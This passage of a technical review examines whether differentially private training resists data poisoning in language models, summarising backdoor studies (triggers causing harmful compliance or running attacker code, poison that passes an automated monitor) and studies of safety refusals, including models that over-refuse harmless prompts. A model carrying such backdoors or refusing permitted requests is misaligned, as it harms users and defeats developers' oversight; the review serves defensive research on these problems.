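| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean data.

Souly and colleagues also tested a different backdoor. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more of them when many fell in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack requires a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned examples. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered through a whole pretraining run, most of them will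 be the only poisoned document in their training step.

Clipping might work better against gibberish than against other poison. Random tokens are unpredictable even to a model that has learned the backdoor, so gibberish documents would probably produce large gradients throughout training. The gradients from fluent poisoned text would probably shrink once the model had learned the backdoor, as they did for the patched images in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

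### Refusals and harmful answers in equal numbers

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Each poisoned example paired a harmful question containing a trigger with a harmful answer. The datasets also included an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger, paired with refusals, and the remaining examples were harmless instructions. A dataset of 1,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones therefore had 100 refusals and 800 harmless instructions.

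Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those that did not. It also refused 93% of requests that contained a similar but incorrect trigger.

A formula that they fitted to these results gives the attack success rate for β poisoned examples among $n$:

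$$\text{attack success} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

This formula predicts that 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. The exact numbers are not very reliable. A similar formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that the researchers taught to switch to German, predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the experiments took between 50 and 90.

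Llama saw as many refusals as harmful answers, but it already refused these questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the two lessons are equally easy to teach. Souly and colleagues had discarded any questions that it answered, and they used its own refusals as training text. The model had little to learn from these refusals, so their gradients were probably small, and clipping would have affected them much less than the harmful answers. A refusal that the model did not already know would have a larger gradient, so clipping would affect it more.

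Lowering the learning rate shrinks every training step, so it roughly approximates reducing the influence of all examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting the learning rate to one sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Teaching the model new refusals would probably also have taken more examples, but Souly and colleagues measured only the backdoor.

### What the count means for a privacy guarantee

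The poisoned share of the data was about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. At the same ε, a DP guarantee would have been equally strong for both, because group privacy depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share. For 250 examples, the largest factor by which they could multiply the probability of an outcome (ignoring δ) is

$$e^{250 \times 1} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{108} \quad\text{at } \varepsilon = 1, \qquad e^{250 \times 0.01} \approx 12.2 \quad\text{at } \varepsilon = 0.01.$$

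The bound at ε = 1 is useless. At ε = 0.01, a behaviour that a clean model shows 0.1% of the time could rise to at most about 1.2%. This assumes that each document counts as one example. If the limit applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, as VaultGemma's does, a typical poisoned document would count as at least two. With 500 poisoned sequences at ε = 0.01, the bound is about 148 times the clean rate, so the same behaviour could rise to almost 15%.

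The constant count helps a developer who uses DP on a growing dataset. With one pass through the data and the same noise and batch size, a larger dataset gives a smaller ε, because each example is less likely to appear in any given batch. The guarantee against a fixed number of poisoned documents therefore gets stronger, whereas if attackers had to control a fixed percentage, the number would grow with the dataset and cancel this benefit. However, the smaller ε would also allow a fixed set of safety demonstrations less influence. The safety staff might have to write more of them as the dataset grew, even if attackers never planted more than 250 documents.

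Souly and colleagues did not train any models with DP, so their results don't show whether a looser ε would have stopped the attack in practice. The nearest comparison is the sentiment classifier of Waheed and colleagues, where DP-SGD at ε = 8 withstood 67 poisoned texts but not 673. The 250 documents fall between those counts, but pretraining a model from scratch is very different from fine-tuning a classifier.

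Other recent tests of DP on language models concern attacks that steal private data. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that uses malicious code supplied with a model. DP-SGD at ε = 4 reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but on tasks that required the model to learn new abilities, it also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The malicious code could also detect DP-SGD and turn it off.

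*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) reports worse results for DP. Its attack, which makes a model memorise private records that the attacker has never seen, succeeded at noise levels that kept the model useful. The paper attributes this to DP limiting each record's effect on the parameters but not on the shape of the loss surface, meaning how the loss changes as the parameters change. That explanation is doubtful, because DP's guarantee covers every property of the finished model, including its loss surface. It seems more likely that the guarantee was too loose for the amount of poison. Some versions of the attack also tamper with the model directly, and limiting each training example's influence does not protect against that.

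### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Developers normally train a pretrained model further to make it helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues ran a small simulation of this training but did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version. They started with two GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned to switch to German, one from 90 poisoned examples among 10,000 and the other from 180. They trained both on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 its success rate fell below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples brought the success rate close to zero.

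In ordinary training, a fairly small number of corrective examples undid most of the damage. An influence limit applied only during fine-tuning would restrict the corrective examples but not the backdoor already in the model, which could make the backdoor harder to remove.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives the rest of a full training pipeline. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to train them to carry out tasks by typing computer commands. This later training included supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences about safety, and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the finished model download and run a program controlled by the attacker.

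With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. Larger models were more vulnerable, since the file path worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model and 51.9% in the middle one.

These models were trained on about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than Souly and colleagues used. The fewest Hu and colleagues tried was 2,500, with the rare string as the trigger. They trained one model this way, and after all the later training its backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. An attacker may therefore need many more than 250 documents to teach a complicated behaviour that survives later training. The measurement is rough, though, and in a model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents the backdoor worked on only 0.8% of prompts.

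Hu and colleagues also found that poison documents stating the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than sample conversations in which a model followed it. For the file path, the 92.7% came from stated rules, while sample conversations reached only 3.2%. Documents that explain when to refuse might likewise teach a model more than sample refusals do. This would be especially useful under an influence limit, which restricts how much each document can change the model, but Hu and colleagues tested only the attack.

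Other experiments on later training have had mixed results. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data installed a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, and clean preference training then deactivated it. But *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that harmless reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor that almost never activated before. Less than 1% of the fine-tuning data in that experiment was poisoned. If an influence limit weakens a backdoor without removing it, a test right after that stage of training might miss the backdoor, and later training could then strengthen it.

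### Clean data that makes the poison stronger

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, adding more clean data made little difference to the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poisoned examples had almost no effect until the researchers added clean ones.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept 5,000 of its replies, which contained only numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users or for no named user. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

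Longer training doesn't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German. Even 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

They found the same effect in three other settings. All the rates below are for inputs that contain the trigger:

| Poison | Behaviour learned | Rate with poison only | Rate with clean data added |
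|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists | answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| 600 outdated bird names | writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| examples of cheating on tasks | giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch | reading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The cheating experiment kept the dataset at 970 examples, so the model with the higher rate was trained on about 194 poisoned examples instead of 970. The trigger was an instruction to care only about passing a grading script. The misaligned answers were to unrelated questions, and without that instruction they were about as rare as in the original model.

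In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model could connect German with either. Clarke and colleagues propose that it mostly connects German with the task, which would explain why German doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the German-speaking source, which leaves the name as the better explanation for the German.

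They express this in a simple regression model. If $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones, the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary questions containing the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

The variable $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constant $a$ represents how hard it is for training to connect the behaviour with the task, and $c$ represents how hard it is to connect the behaviour with the trigger. With the illustrative values $a$ = 50 and $c$ = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples on their own give $L$ ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples ($q$ = 1) raises $L$ to about 0.76. With the same clean data but only 250 poisoned examples, $L$ ≈ 0.14. In the German experiment, the model needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the behaviour, even with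 100,000 clean ones.

Clean data has to resemble the poison to help the attack. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a study of poison that survives defences applied to the data, found that clean data can also weaken an attack. In Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment, the refusals closely resembled the poisoned examples, since both began with harmful questions and only the poisoned ones had a trigger. The refusals may therefore have helped the model connect compliance with the trigger, but the experiment did not vary the two numbers separately.

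A similar contrast might help a model learn a rare safety lesson. A developer could add ordinary answers to harmless chemistry questions alongside the refusals about nerve agents, so that the model connects refusing with the danger instead of with chemistry in general. This could make the refusals more effective without any example exceeding the influence limit. In the regression model, however, even unlimited clean data cannot raise $L$ above $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, so a few demonstrations would still teach only part of the lesson.

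Group privacy still applies when clean data strengthens the poison, because DP limits the effect of adding an example to any training set. In the German experiment, the full mixture differs from the 100,000 clean lists alone by 5,000 examples, so limiting the attacker to a tenfold increase would require an ε of about 0.0005. At ε = 0.01, the bound allows a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. This assumes the developer already had the clean lists. If the attacker planted them too, the group grows to 105,000 examples.

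The choice of optimiser might matter more in practice than this bound. Clarke and colleagues repeated the German experiment on another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, using plain gradient steps instead of AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. The model never answered in German when the prompt mentioned Michael. The basic form of DP-SGD also takes plain steps, so it might stop this attack even at an ε too large for a useful guarantee. In the bird-name experiment, though, Qwen3-8B trained with plain steps used the 19th-century style whether or not the prompt contained the name. Clarke and colleagues did not test clipping or noise.

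Inspecting examples one at a time would not catch the number lists, since none of them contains any German. Training a test model on only the suspicious lists would not reveal the problem either. Other kinds of poison can also pass inspection. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude write training data that passed an automated monitor and still made a small model misaligned.

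*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes an indirect poisoning method that teaches a model a secret response that appears nowhere in its training data. The method is meant to let a dataset's owner detect whether someone has trained a model on it. Bouaziz and colleagues design each poisoned text so that its gradient points as closely as possible in the direction that would teach the response. Clipping would shorten that gradient without changing its direction, so enough of these texts might still teach the response.

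## What private training does to rare groups and unusual examples

Since 2019, fairness researchers have measured how private training affects rare but legitimate data by comparing ordinary and private models group by group.

### Faces, tweets, animals and Reddit posts

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, compared private and ordinary training on several tasks in which some groups supplied little of the data. One network learned to classify faces by gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. DP-SGD lowered its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. The test set had the same proportions, so it contained only about 83 darker-skinned faces. Another network estimated age from 60,000 photographs. Across 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour, the private model tended to do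 worse on the smaller groups, and accuracy fell most for the groups on which the ordinary model was already weak.

In the next task, a language model classified tweets as positive or negative. The training data had 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Private models with ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99 learned the standard tweets almost perfectly, but their accuracy dropped much more than the ordinary model's on the African-American English tweets.

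This experiment resembles a backdoor test. Private training was too slow on the original tweets, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added an emoji to 90% of them as a hint, chosen by the tweet's dialect and sentiment. A model could classify most of the African-American English tweets just by learning two emojis, each of which appeared in about 450 of them. Each emoji was a rare token that predicted a label, like "cf" in the Llama experiment, and private training made these harmless tokens harder to learn too.

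On a set of 60,000 nature photographs, the private model (ε = 4.67) nearly matched the ordinary one on the large classes, such as birds (20,574 images). It did much worse on the smaller ones, the smallest of which was ray-finned fish (1,119 images). Reptiles were an exception, as both models classified them well despite the relatively small number of images.

The last task was predicting the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with a limit on each user's influence. Overall accuracy was about 18% with or without DP, but the private model used a smaller vocabulary. It was less accurate than the non-private model for users who used between 500 and 1,000 different words, and much more accurate for users with tiny vocabularies. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that posts made up of common words produce small updates that agree with those of many other users, so clipping doesn't shorten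 them and the noise has little effect. Posts with unusual words produce large updates, which clipping shortens and noise then obscures.

### Clipping and noise together

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested which part of DP-SGD lowers accuracy on rare groups by cutting the number of 8s in MNIST from 5,851 to 500 and leaving about 6,000 images of each other digit. An ordinary model classified 97% of 8s correctly. Clipping alone lowered this to 93%, and so did noise alone. Clipping and noise together (ε = 6.23) lowered it to 77%, while accuracy on 2s fell only from 99% to 98%.

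A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s and about 28 of each common digit. With noise alone, the gradients of the 8s were long enough to outweigh the noise. With clipping alone, their shortened gradients could still slowly adjust the parts of the network that other digits didn't affect. With both, each image's gradient had a length of at most 1, and the noise had a typical size of 0.8 in every direction. Even if all the gradients for a digit pointed the same way, their sum would be at most about three times the typical noise for the 8s, compared with about 35 times for the 2s.

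After 60 passes through the data, the average gradient of the 8s, measured before clipping, was still about 110. The model still had a lot to learn about 8s but could not make progress. Longer training did not close the gap, and larger batches narrowed it but also increased ε. With only 50 images of 8s, the private model failed to learn the digit at any ε below 10.

Oprea and Jagielski found that clipping without noise did much less collateral damage than private training. The same pattern appeared on MNIST, where the rare digit lost 4 points with clipping alone and 20 with private training. A developer who wants to resist poisoning and does not need a privacy guarantee could therefore leave out the noise and probably keep more of the rare lessons.

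### A separate limit for each group

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* repeated the MNIST experiment and found a much larger drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on 2s and by 68 points on 8s, from 93% to 25%.

The difference from the earlier 77% probably comes from the learning rate, which was 0.01 instead of 0.05. When training clips nearly every gradient, raising the clipping limit fivefold has much the same effect as raising the learning rate fivefold, because the noise grows with the limit. With a limit of 5 instead of 1, accuracy on 8s fell by only 0.11, to about 82%. Much of the 0.68 drop therefore came from steps too small for the model to finish learning, which hurt the rare digit most.

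The paper's remedy gives each group its own clipping limit. In each batch, the algorithm counts how many gradients in each group exceed a base limit $C_0$, and adds noise to these counts to keep them private. The limit for group $k$ is then

$$C_k = C_0\left(1 + \frac{\text{share of group } k \text{ above } C_0}{\text{share of all examples above } C_0}\right).$$

If 60% of the 8s exceed the base limit compared with 30% of all images, the 8s get a limit of $3C_0$. A digit with a share of 15% gets $1.5C_0$. The algorithm scales the noise to the largest limit, so the DP guarantee still covers every example. These are the losses in accuracy compared with ordinary training, all at ε = 6.55:

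| Method | All digits | 2s | 8s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit, $C$ = 1 | 0.108 | 0.071 | 0.681 |
| One limit, $C$ = 3 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.201 |
| One limit, $C$ = 5 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.110 |
| Weights based on group size | 0.150 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| Group-specific limits, $C_0$ = 1 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.043 |

Weighting the groups by size made the losses on 2s and 8s equal, but it doubled the loss on 2s. Setting a separate limit for each group reduced both losses. The largest of these limits came close to 3 during training, so the most useful comparison is with a single limit of 3 for all groups. The average loss was similar, but the 8s lost 0.04 with separate limits, compared with 0.20 with the single limit.

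The method works only if the developer knows which group each example belongs to. It also applies a group's looser limit to every example in that group, including any poisoned ones. If the groups were topics, an attacker could write poisoned examples about the topic with the loosest limit. Poisoned examples with long gradients could also raise that limit, especially in a small group.

### When the larger group loses more

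The smaller group does not always lose more. The same paper used logistic regression to predict income from two sets of census records, called Adult and Dutch, and compared the losses for men and women:

| Records | Men | Women | Accuracy lost, men | Accuracy lost, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 30,527 | 14,695 | 0.074 | 0.028 |
| Adult, equal groups | 14,000 | 14,000 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
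| Dutch, original | 30,273 | 30,147 | 0.153 | 0.046 |
| Dutch, fewer women | 30,000 | 10,000 | 0.086 | 0.240 |

In the original Adult data, men were the majority but still lost more accuracy than women under private training. In the original Dutch data, the groups were almost equal in size and the ordinary model was more accurate for men, but men again lost more. Women lost more only when the researchers removed two thirds of the women's records from the Dutch data.

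In each case, the group that lost more had longer gradients under private training. The paper explains this with a bound on how far a private training step can distort the average gradient of a group. If the group has $b$ examples in the batch with gradient lengths $|g_i|$, the expected error is at most

$$\frac{1}{b}\Big(\text{noise} + \sum_i \max(0,\ |g_i| - C)\Big).$$

With a clipping limit of 1 and noise of size 1, the bound is about 0.54 for a group of 28 examples with gradients of length 1.5. For a group of two such examples, it is 1.0, because the noise is divided among fewer examples. If those two examples instead have gradients of length 5, the bound rises to 4.5. In this example, being hard to fit raises a group's bound more than being small does.

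Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020), in *Neither Private Nor Fair*, tested a wider range of group sizes. They trained networks to recognise smiles in 30,000 celebrity photographs and varied the share of men from 30% down to 0.1%. They report that, with 30% men, DP increased the disparity between women and men by 5.1 points at ε = 16.2 and by 5.2 points at ε = 4.98. With 0.1% men (30 in the data), the increases were 19 and 52 points, respectively.

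The figures of about 5 points may overstate the effect of DP, because the ordinary model may have had most of that gap too. Farrand and colleagues also report that the gap was similar without DP and at every privacy level until the share of men fell to 0.1%. DP probably added to the gap, since it widened during private training but stayed roughly constant during ordinary training.

The strictest setting they tried, ε = 1.15, produced the smallest gap between the two groups on the data with 30% men, partly because the private model had become much worse at recognising smiles overall. On the data with 10% men, overall accuracy at that setting was 71%, compared with 92% for an ordinary model.

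### Feature size, clipping and imbalance

A group can lose accuracy because it is small, because clipping shortens its gradients more, or because the features that identify it are faint. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, separate these causes in a simplified model. Each example has two parts, one containing a feature that reveals the right label and the other containing random background. They derive an upper limit on the test loss, and one term in it is the lasting error caused by privacy noise. If one substitutes their definitions, this term is proportional to

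$$\frac{\sigma}{C} \cdot \frac{1}{\gamma} \cdot \frac{u + b}{u},$$

where σ is the size of the noise, $C$ the clipping limit, γ the group's share of the data, $u$ the size of its feature and $b$ the typical size of the background.

Cutting a group's share from 10% to 1% makes this term ten times larger. The last factor is 2 when the feature is the same size as the background and 5 when it is a quarter as large, so a fainter feature raises the term even if the group is just as common. Clipping contributes to this factor because a larger $u + b$ makes the gradient longer, and longer gradients are cut more. A separate term shrinks as training continues, and a higher clipping limit makes it shrink faster. This may be why a higher limit helped so much in the MNIST experiment, where the steps had been too small.

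Xu and Chen tested the effect of group size on MNIST at ε = 3 by varying the number of 5s while keeping 3,000 images of every other digit. Accuracy on 5s was 97% with 3,000 images, 93% with 500 and 71% with 100. They also made features smaller by shrinking the digits and padding the edges, and 75% padding lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. They trained all of these models with DP, so part of each drop may reflect a harder task, since an ordinary model would probably also do worse with 100 examples or tiny digits.

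### Learning from a single example

Some examples are so unusual that they don't belong to any sizeable group. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that an accurate model must learn from many such examples, even though most of them may be useless.

He measures memorisation by asking what would happen if one example were missing. For an example with input $x$ and label $y$, the score is

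$$\text{mem} = \Pr[\text{model gives } y \text{ for } x \text{ when trained with the example}] - \Pr[\text{the same, when trained without it}].$$

If the model gets an example's label right 95% of the time when the example is in its training data and 20% of the time when it isn't, the score is 0.75. A common example usually has a score near zero, because the model can learn the same thing from similar examples.

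Feldman treats data as a mixture of many types, such as birds of different species seen from different angles. Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, and future inputs will come from the same mixture:

- Common types make up 70% of the mixture.
- Another 20% comes from 2,000 uncommon types, each of which accounts for one input in 10,000.
- The last 10% comes from 100,000 oddities, each of which accounts for one input in a million.

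On average, about 736 uncommon types and 990 oddities will appear exactly once in the training set. The model can't tell which are which, since it has seen only one example of each. These uncommon types make up 7.4% of future inputs, and the oddities make up 0.1%. A model that learns from all of these examples can handle those inputs, while one that ignores them all may get nearly all of those inputs wrong. The model therefore does best to learn from every example, although more than half are oddities that will almost never come up again.

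Feldman's theorem turns this into a minimum cost for each single example that the model fails to learn:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau \times (\text{single examples not learned}).$$

Here τ is the expected frequency of a type that has appeared once. In the example above, it is about 0.43/10,000. Feldman also calculates τ for 50,000 samples from 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the samples are the only one of their type, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. The best possible error rate is about 15%, and a model that learns none of these one-of-a-type samples has an error rate about 7 points higher.

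The argument relies on the assumptions that the model can't work out the label from the rest of the data, and that learning one example helps with others of its type. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on ordinary image classifiers. They estimated memorisation scores on MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, and found that the memorised examples were a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers and correctly labelled but atypical images. Removing these examples from the training data significantly lowered accuracy. They also found pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set. Removing the training image made the model much less accurate on the matching test image but had no significant effect on other test images.

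DP directly limits the memorisation score. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), shows that for small ε the score is at most about ε times the probability of getting the label right without the example, plus δ. At ε = 1, a single example can raise a 10% chance of the right label to at most about 27%, so the model will usually fail on similar inputs, whether the example comes from an uncommon group or is an oddity.

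In Feldman's model, learning an unusual example is nearly harmless because similar inputs almost never come up. But a planted example can look just like an unusual one, and the attacker decides how often its trigger appears. Learning from every single example is therefore no longer clearly the best policy when poisoning is possible.

Feldman also counts all errors equally, so errors on a kind of request that makes up one input in a million hardly affect the result. But a wrong answer to a question about nerve agents could matter far more than thousands of ordinary errors. A developer could therefore have good reason to want the model to learn a safety lesson that does almost nothing for average accuracy.

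### Atypical examples and shared features

In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse how DP-SGD interferes with this kind of learning. In their model, each example contains a signal shared by its whole class and a pattern of its own. The patterns look like noise, but they differ between classes, so a network can classify examples correctly either by learning the shared signal or by memorising patterns.

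Privacy noise affects the second route much more. A shared signal lies along one direction, so only the noise in that direction interferes with it. A pattern spreads over many dimensions, and the noise in their bound grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. For 1,000 dimensions the square root is about 32, whereas the factor for a shared signal is about 2.7 for a bound that holds with 95% probability.

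Zhang and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD harms long-tailed data more than data in general. The theorem alone doesn't prove this, because it gives upper limits on the two errors, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee a higher error. But their experiments support the conclusion. On artificial data, ordinary networks could reach high accuracy from the patterns even with almost no shared signal. Private networks were nearly perfect when the shared signal was strong and did badly when it was weak, however distinctive the patterns were.

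They also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. They measured how much each test image added to the variation within its class, and treated the images that added most as the long tail. Private networks were much less accurate on long-tail images than on typical ones, while ordinary networks were about equally accurate on both.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an example belongs to the long tail because it is atypical, not merely infrequent. A badly written 3 belongs there even though MNIST contains thousands of 3s, because it lacks the features that most of them share. Conversely, a small class can be easy for a private model to learn if its members share a strong feature, which might explain the results for reptiles in the nature photographs.

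Li and colleagues make a similar distinction and add a third category. Some examples are unusual because their class is small, some are atypical members of a large class, and some are wrong. A photograph of a lobster against a cluttered background is atypical, while a crab labelled as a lobster is an error. DP limits memorisation of both kinds. Li and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating them alike, because a model should learn from atypical examples and ignore errors.

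### Which rare refusals might survive

These experiments mostly used image classifiers, and none taught a model to refuse requests. If the same pattern holds for language models, whether private training preserves a lesson will depend less on the number of demonstrations than on how much they have in common with the rest of the training data.

Suppose only forty documents show a refusal to help with nerve agents, but thousands show refusals to help with bombs, poisons and malware. Many requests in both groups share a feature, such as a stated wish to hurt people. The model can learn to refuse requests with that feature from the common examples, so it needs to learn little from the forty documents. With private training, it would probably still learn to refuse to help with nerve agents.

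Now suppose the dangerous request looks like a routine laboratory question, and only an unusual combination of ingredients shows that it is dangerous. The common refusals don't help, because the request shares none of their features. Thousands of ordinary chemistry answers may even teach the model to comply. The model would have to memorise that combination from a few documents, which is the kind of learning DP-SGD suppresses most.

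Xu and Chen's formula assumes that the features of different groups have nothing in common, which is close to this second case, so it may be too pessimistic about the first.

Pretraining without DP can supply shared features before private fine-tuning. Xu and Chen cite a 2023 study by Berrada and colleagues, which found only marginal differences between groups when developers pretrained on large datasets and fine-tuned privately with large batches. The benefit depends on how well the pretrained features suit the new task. When Xu and Chen privately fine-tuned a pretrained network on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 91% on upright images, 66% on images rotated by 22.5 degrees and 37% on those rotated by 67.5 degrees. Similarly, whether a language model keeps a new refusal might depend on whether pretraining taught it to recognise the danger.

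Shared features could also help an attacker. The attacker could choose a trigger that resembles ordinary text, rather than a meaningless one such as "cf", and pair it with a response that the model already tends to give. This backdoor would depend less on memorising a few strange examples, so it might survive private training for the same reason as a refusal that resembles many others.

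## Safety training with few demonstrations and with differential privacy

Ordinary safety training needs only a few hundred example refusals to cover many kinds of harmful request, so most refusals have a lot in common.

### A few hundred refusals

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned several language models on 20,000 general instructions plus 0 to 2,000 safety examples. For the safety examples, they randomly sampled questions from a collection of people's attempts to get harmful answers out of a chatbot, rewrote them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write the responses, which were mostly refusals. With no safety examples, a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Scores on general benchmarks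 hardly changed.

Newer models seem to need fewer. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, added 100, 200 or 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary responses and went through the data ten times. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary responses from a dataset called Alpaca:

| Refusals added | Refused on AdvBench | Refused on HarmBench | Average refused on four harmful test sets | Harmless look-alikes refused |
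|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 22% | 38% | 9% |
| 100 | 92% | 53% | 82% | 22% |
| 200 | 97% | 70% | 88% | 25% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 91% | 34% |

The counts are rough. For another model, Mistral-7B, with a different set of ordinary responses, the average was 87% with 100 refusals, 67% with 200 and 87% with 500.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, put 200 safety examples in a training set of 2,000 and used it to train 15 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Thirteen of the 15 models complied with at most 5% of the harmful prompts in a test called XSTest.

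### Why so few are enough

A pretrained model can apparently already recognise many dangerous requests. An and colleagues tested this by training models on responses without the requests. Training on 500 refusals this way raised Gemma-2-9B's average refusal rate from 42% to 88%, close to the 92% it reached when the training data included the requests. Llama-3.1-8B gained much less, reaching 62%, compared with 91% with the requests included.

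Bianchi and colleagues saw something similar. Without safety training, their model usually answered safely when asked whether a hateful claim was true, but wrote an argument for the same claim when told to. Safety training therefore had to teach the model to act on a distinction it could already make.

Results on long-tailed data suggest that refusals of this common kind should hold up fairly well when each example's influence is limited, though none of these three studies used such a limit.

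### Dangers that the sample misses

A few hundred refusals can still include almost none about an unusual danger. If one in 500 questions in a collection concerns a rare kind of weapon, a random sample of 500 contains one such question on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Si and colleagues chose their 200 examples to cover seven categories, including violent crime, privacy, and guns and illegal weapons. That averages about 29 examples per category, and no category is specifically for chemical or biological weapons.

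The model may not extend what it has learned to such a request. In the table above, training on 100 refusals was enough for 92% on AdvBench but only 53% on HarmBench, so the lesson carried over much better to some requests than to others. Bianchi and colleagues found that the form of the request matters too. Models that learned to refuse questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models that had learned from instructions. Changing the type of danger could weaken refusals more than changing the grammar does. Bianchi and colleagues say they can't tell whether their models are more harmful in some categories than in others, because they didn't label their test instructions by category.

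### Too many refusals

A developer could write more demonstrations to make up for an influence limit, but extra refusals can make a model too cautious with harmless prompts. Bianchi and colleagues' LLaMA model, trained with 2,000 safety examples, responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Models that Si and colleagues trained on 200 examples failed to comply with 11% to 36% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

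Much of this comes from how people word refusals. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal into a stock phrase ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a reason. They then trained models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only what the refusals contained. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Content of the refusals | Complied with harmful requests (two test sets) | Complied with harmless look-alikes (XSTest) |
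|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase only | 3%, 2% | 48% |
| Stock phrase and reason | 2%, 2% | 39% |
| Reason only | 2%, 6% | 71% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 4%, 5% | 80% |

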